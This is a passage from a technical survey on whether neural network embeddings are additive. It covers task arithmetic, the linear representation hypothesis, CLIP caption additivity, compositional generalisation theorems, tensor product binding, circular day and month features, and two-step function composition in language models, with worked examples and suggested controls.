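Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define ideal task arithmetic as each task vector changing the outputs on its own task's inputs and nowhere else, and they point out that weight disentanglement is equivalent to this. Disentanglement is therefore a necessary condition for ideal task arithmetic, but it explains little about why task arithmetic succeeds. Their findings about pre-training and the kernel explain more, because they bear on why a network would be disentangled.

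The formula is also less compositional than it looks. Since the tasks share no inputs, at most one term of the sum is non-zero for any given input. Disentanglement therefore guarantees that two skills can coexist, but not that they will work together on an input that needs both.

It even implies that task analogies should fail. If the vectors for tasks A, B and C changed outputs only on their own inputs, no combination of them could improve a fourth task with different inputs. An analogy works only if the vectors also change outputs on the fourth task's inputs in a helpful way. Li and colleagues' proof for new tasks similarly requires the new task's pattern to overlap with that of at least one task already learned.

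Disentanglement also does not show that tasks use separate parts of the network. In the two-weight model, let task A's input be (1,1) and task B's (1,−1), with a correct output of 1 for both. The task vectors are (0.5,0.5) and (0.5,−0.5). Each gives the right output on its own task and zero on the other, so the model is perfectly disentangled. Yet both tasks change both weights, and the merged model has weights (1,0), so it performs both tasks with the same single weight.

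## What additivity implies about a network's internal structure

Theorems support the claim that a network needs additive vectors to handle new combinations, but only under strong assumptions. Readers of *king* − *man* + *woman* usually make the much weaker inference in the other direction, that additive vectors show that a network combines parts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store concepts as directions and combine them by addition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims within it: that each concept lies along a single line, and that a hidden state is a sum of a few such concepts drawn from a very large set. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, call the hypothesis a family of claims. A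 constant offset between words and the weights of a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off a hidden state) are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different mathematical objects, so a probe's success is not automatically evidence for constant offsets.

Park and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known formal account in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) credits them with linking three senses of "linear": a concept is a subspace, a probe can read it, and an intervention can change it.

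Their account concerns the last step of a language model. The model computes a vector λ(x) from a text x, and each word y has an output vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept such as male–female has two values, and pairs of words that differ only in that value define it. The concept is linear among the output words if differences such as γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*) share a direction. It is linear among the text vectors if adding some direction to λ(x) makes female words more likely than male ones without affecting unrelated concepts such as English–French.

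Park and colleagues measure angles with the causal inner product, under which the directions for concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. This inner product converts a direction found from word pairs into one that steers the model.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method covers only two-valued concepts with single-token word pairs, and that it can be unclear which concept the words in a pair differ in. The account also concerns only directions, not lengths, so it does not guarantee additivity. It derives what follows if a concept is linear, but gives no reason to expect that it will be.

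### Additive captions and independent factors

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager and colleagues give a reason for additivity in models like CLIP, which match images with captions. In their setting, the log-probability of caption x with image y is u_x·v_y plus a constant, where u_x and v_y are the two embeddings. They prove that a set of captions has additive embeddings exactly when the factors in the captions are independent given any image. The main assumption is that the image vectors span the whole space.

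Take captions that combine two animals with two settings. The dot product of their interaction term with an image vector is

log [ P(camel, desert) · P(penguin, snow) / ( P(camel, snow) · P(penguin, desert) ) ]

If the caption embeddings are additive, this logarithm is zero for every image. Conversely, if it is zero for a set of images whose embeddings span the space, the interaction term must be zero. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a camel in a desert or a penguin in snow, and the model assigns 49% to each of those captions and 1% to each mixed caption. The logarithm is then about 7.8, so additive caption embeddings cannot produce these probabilities.

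Exact independence is a strong assumption, so Trager and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not require it. If, for a given image, the most likely animal is the same in every setting and the most likely setting is the same for every animal, then replacing the captions' embeddings with their closest additive approximation does not change the model's top answer for that image.

One test of the approximation used photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. One dataset, MIT-States, has 28,175 possible pairs, which an additive scheme reduces to 360 vectors. The vector for each attribute or object was an average over all the captions that contain it. For comparison, the test also used ordinary captions that name only the attribute or only the object.

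| Dataset | Caption vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | One per pair | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Separate captions | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Averaged parts | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | One per pair | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Separate captions | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Averaged parts | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

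If CLIP's caption vectors were exactly additive, the averaged parts would score the same as the vectors for whole pairs. On MIT-States, the averaged parts score higher, so the interaction terms are real but mostly unhelpful there. On UT Zappos, dropping the interaction terms lowers the score on pairs by 1.6 points.

Interaction terms can also carry meaning. In "a photo of a green house", the word *house* changes how an image generator renders *green*. Given the averaged parts for "green" and "house" instead, the generator draws a house that is green.

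For captions, the theorem turns additivity into a statement about probabilities, as the attribute model did for word statistics. It places no condition on how the text encoder computes its vectors.

### When new combinations force additivity

The strongest claim in favour of additivity comes from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh. They assume a fixed encoder and train a linear readout for each concept on some of the possible combinations. They then impose three requirements:

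- The readouts must be able to express every combination of concept values.
- Whichever permitted training set one uses, the readouts must classify every combination correctly.
- The predicted probabilities must not depend on which training set that was.

For two-valued concepts and readouts trained by gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, the embeddings must provably be additive, and the offsets of different concepts must be perpendicular. The proof covers any training set that consists of either one more than half of all the combinations, or one combination plus those that differ from it in a single concept. The converse also holds.

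The *king* and *queen* example shows where the constraint comes from. With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four words. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can be worked out by hand for a readout that separates male from female:

| Positions | Trained on | Result for the fourth word |
|---|---|---|
| *queen* moved to (5,2), not additive | *man*, *woman*, *king* | *queen* classified as male |
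| Original parallelogram, offsets not perpendicular | *man*, *woman*, *queen* | *king* exactly on the boundary |
| *king* at (4,0), *queen* at (4,2), additive and perpendicular | Any three | Correct, always with the same boundary |

Trained on *king*, *queen* and *woman*, the readout classifies *man* correctly even when *queen* is at (5,2) and the set is not additive. A single successful generalisation therefore does not require additivity. The theorem relies on the stronger assumption that the readout succeeds, with identical probabilities, after training on any permitted training set.

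Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case requirement and that identical probabilities are an idealisation. In practice, a developer trains the encoder once, on one dataset. The restriction to linear readouts matters just as much. A network with further non-linear layers could use an arrangement that no linear readout can handle, so the "requires" in the paper's title applies only to embeddings that are read linearly.

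The empirical check covers the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models. An additive model explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the part of the embeddings that the readouts use, after the variation was equalised across directions. A random baseline explained 12% to 42%. Departures from additivity can therefore make up more than half of the variation that the readouts use. Offsets for the same concept had an average similarity of about .54, and offsets for different concepts about .1, compared with .32 for different concepts in a network with random weights.

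They then trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on all three datasets, and the network with random weights was the least additive and the least accurate. This fits the theorem, although better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

### One parallelogram, many possible features

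If four vectors form a parallelogram, multiplying them all by the same invertible matrix gives another parallelogram, so the offsets remain exactly additive even if the angle between them changes. In the original example, royalty adds (3,1) and femaleness adds (0,2), at an angle of about 72 degrees. Subtracting a third of the first coordinate from the second turns the offsets into (3,0) and (0,2), which are perpendicular. Adding the first coordinate to the second instead turns them into (3,4) and (0,2), which are about 37 degrees apart.

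Which version is right can't be determined from a language model's outputs. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the output vectors by an invertible matrix and the text vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every next-word probability unchanged. Yao and colleagues find a similar freedom in attention, where the angles between the vectors being compared depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, though this choice does not affect the hidden states.

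Constant offsets stay constant under any such change, but cosines and lengths generally do not. This complicates claims that concepts are perpendicular, because for any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them perpendicular. The causal inner product is therefore informative only to the extent that one rule, fixed in advance, works for many concepts at once.

The features are not unique either. Let r be the amount of royalty in a word and f the amount of femaleness. Leaving out the constant, the word's vector is r(3,1) + f(0,2), which equals p(3,3) + q(3,−1), where p = (r + f)/2 and q = (r − f)/2. A network that computed p and q, neither of which has a name in English, would produce the same four vectors as one that computed royalty and femaleness. Sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are zero, reduces this ambiguity, but Yao and colleagues note that it generally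 does not remove it.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, finding such a property in a model cannot show which internal mechanism produces its behaviour.

### Binding words to roles

A plain sum also ignores word order, so adding the vectors for *dog*, *bites* and *man* gives the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Adding vectors for the roles doesn't help, because *dog* + agent + *man* + patient is the same sum whether the dog or the man does the biting. A vector that distinguishes the sentences has to record which word goes with which role.

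Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems*, proposed multiplying before adding. The tensor product of a word vector and a role vector is a table that contains every entry of one times every entry of the other. Let *dog* be (1,0), *man* (0,1), the agent role (1,1) and the patient role (1,−1). Leaving out the verb, and writing each table row by row with a semicolon between rows:

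| Sentence | Agent table | Patient table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 1, −1) | (1, 1; 1, −1) |
| Man bites dog | (0, 0; 1, 1) | (1, −1; 0, 0) | (1, −1; 1, 1) |

The sums now differ, and each word can be recovered. For the first sentence, taking the dot product of each row with (1,1) and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives the agent, (1,0), which is *dog*. The same steps with (1,−1) give (0,1), which is *man*. However, this representation is larger, since 300-entry words and ten roles need 3,000 entries.

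This scheme is additive in one sense but not in another. If the two factors are the agent's identity and the patient's identity, each sentence's vector is the sum of an agent part and a patient part, with no interaction term. The same is true of the plain sum that ignores order, so both would get a perfect score on an additivity test over agents and patients, even though the plain sum doesn't show who bit whom.

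If the two factors are instead the word and its role, the tensor product fails the test badly. The interaction term for *dog* as agent, *dog* as patient, *man* as agent and *man* as patient is (0, 2; 0, −2). The tensor product combines parts in a fully systematic way, and it depends on the vectors not being additive.

Uselis and colleagues describe an image by a list of concepts, such as "cat" and "person", and acknowledge that the list leaves out which attributes belong to which objects and how the objects relate. A cat on a person and a person on a cat can have the same list, so the necessity theorem does not cover this part of composition.

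### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They asked whether such a circle is a single feature or a combination of simpler ones. By their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle on which each day appears equally often meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate of a day narrows down the other.

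"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to search for multi-dimensional features. These autoencoders approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The paper grouped similar dictionary vectors and scored each group for irreducibility, meaning how poorly it can be split into simpler features. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups.

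Researchers tested whether models use the circles that represent days and months by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 questions about days and 143 of the 144 about months, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. The researchers then changed the hidden state's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

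A natural inference is that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle. Rotation would be systematic but not additive. Suppose the four seasons, starting with spring, lie at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1). The answer depends on the starting season and the number of seasons to wait. For spring and autumn, with a wait of zero or one, the interaction term is (1,0) − (0,1) − (−1,0) + (0,−1) = (2,−2), but additivity requires it to be zero.

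Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The circle of months is visible at the word *August* throughout the network. But at the final token, where the model combines the two inputs, the circle doesn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge by layer 18.

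Moving part of the hidden state between prompts confirmed this. When the state from "6+8=" was put into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, states from questions about months made the model complete an ordinary sum with the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model distinguished 3 from 15 at this stage, although both lead to March.

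Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's perceptron, account for most of that layer's contribution. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. They encode the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which are natural for decimal numbers. So the computation involves circles, but not the easily visible circle of months. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed only that the model reads the month from that circle, not that it calculates by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only addition questions, so other models may work differently.

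A second correction is that the circle of days does not seem to represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues had suspected it might, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that clock times shift a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a separate late–early direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

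Day and hour therefore combine almost additively. Of the three directions with the most variation, one varies almost entirely with the hour and the other two almost entirely with the day. The circle lies within a single factor, which the formula m + a_i + b_j allows because the contributions b_j can have any arrangement. Circles are evidence against the claim that every concept lies along a line, but they are compatible with hidden states being sums of concepts. Engels and colleagues still treat hidden states as sums, with multidimensional features as the terms.

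### Two routes to a two-step answer

A more direct test of composition is whether a model computes the intermediate step of a two-step task. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, x is a film, f(x) is its director and g(f(x)) is the director's year of birth. In another, the model must translate a word's antonym into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples and did not name the steps.

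Llama 3 3B often failed to combine steps that it could do separately. Among queries for which it could do every step, it failed on 20% to 100%, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, both now superseded.

For the queries that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the intermediate word in each layer. They scored its presence by rank, giving 1 if it was the lens's top word, 0.5 if it was second, and so on. For Spanish antonyms, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word, but for directors' birth years, the director never appeared. Overall, 82% of queries scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The score had little to do with accuracy on the task, so the model can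 answer correctly whether or not the intermediate word appears.

They then asked which tasks take the direct route. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit a single offset from the input vectors of the words x to the output vectors of the answers, then measured how well it predicted the remaining answers. Tasks where the offset fitted better showed a weaker trace of the intermediate step. Across tasks, the offset's fit accounted for 65% of the variation in this trace in Llama 3 3B and 66% on average over five models. The fit of a general linear map, which can also rotate and stretch, accounted for 53% on average.

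This is the reverse of what one would expect if a constant offset were a sign of stepwise composition. The algebra suggests why. If f adds one offset and g adds another, then

g(f(x)) = (x + t_f) + t_g = x + (t_f + t_g)

If f and g each add a fixed offset to a vector, a network can learn the sum of the offsets and compute g(f(x)) in one step, without ever representing f(x). The same holds for linear maps, since two matrices multiply into one. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models apply a well-represented combination as a single operation and compose in steps when no such shortcut is available. The offset from *king* to *queen* could likewise be a relation that the model has learned directly, rather than one it composes from simpler relations.

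The evidence has weak points. The correlation for Llama 3 3B is based on 12 tasks, because six others had too few correct answers. The lens may also miss an intermediate word that the model stores in another form. With a different decoding method, the figure dropped from 65% to 30%.

A causal test gave partial support. A hidden state was taken from a run on German antonyms, at the point where the English antonym was most visible, and inserted into a run on Spanish antonyms. This made the Spanish antonym of the first run's word more likely, as expected if the state carried the English antonym as an intermediate step. The effects were smaller for questions about products and companies.

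The measure of fit has another problem. The answers to the film task are all years, and their output vectors probably lie close together. An offset from films in general to years in general could therefore fit well without linking any film to its own year.

### Controls for a claim of additivity

Fournier and colleagues used shuffled pairs as a control for word embeddings, and the same control would expose that problem here. The offset should fit much worse when each film is paired with another director's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick report no such control.

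Single-term baselines test whether each term of a sum is needed. Trager and colleagues, for example, used CLIP to find a particular garment from a caption such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch". They took the vector of the caption with the plain word "shirt", added the average image vector of the particular shirt and subtracted that of shirts in general. The retrieval score, out of 100, was 17.6 with the caption alone, 22.1 without the subtraction and 37.0 with all three terms.

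The subtraction matters here, unlike in Park and Cho's task analogies. This may be partly because it cancels what all image vectors share, since CLIP places images and captions in different regions of its embedding space.

Testing an additive model on held-out combinations guards against a misleadingly good fit. For a table with r rows and c columns, an additive model explains, on average, (r + c − 2)/(rc − 1) of the variation in random vectors. That is 18% for a ten-by-ten table but 67% for a two-by-two table, so a high figure for a single parallelogram of four vectors is little evidence of additivity. Uselis and colleagues test classification on unseen combinations, but they calculate the additive parts by averaging over all combinations, so their measure of additivity does not test predictions on unseen ones.

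A stricter test would estimate the parts from some combinations and predict the vectors of the others. In the earlier example of ten ranks and ten professions, the 19 vectors in the first row and column would predict the other 81:

v(i,j) = v(i,1) + v(1,j) − v(1,1)

Each prediction is an ordinary analogy, scored by its distance from the true vector instead of by the nearest word. The other two controls use the same table. The single-term baselines use v(i,1) or v(1,j) alone as the prediction, and the shuffled control shuffles the vectors within each row before the predictions are made.
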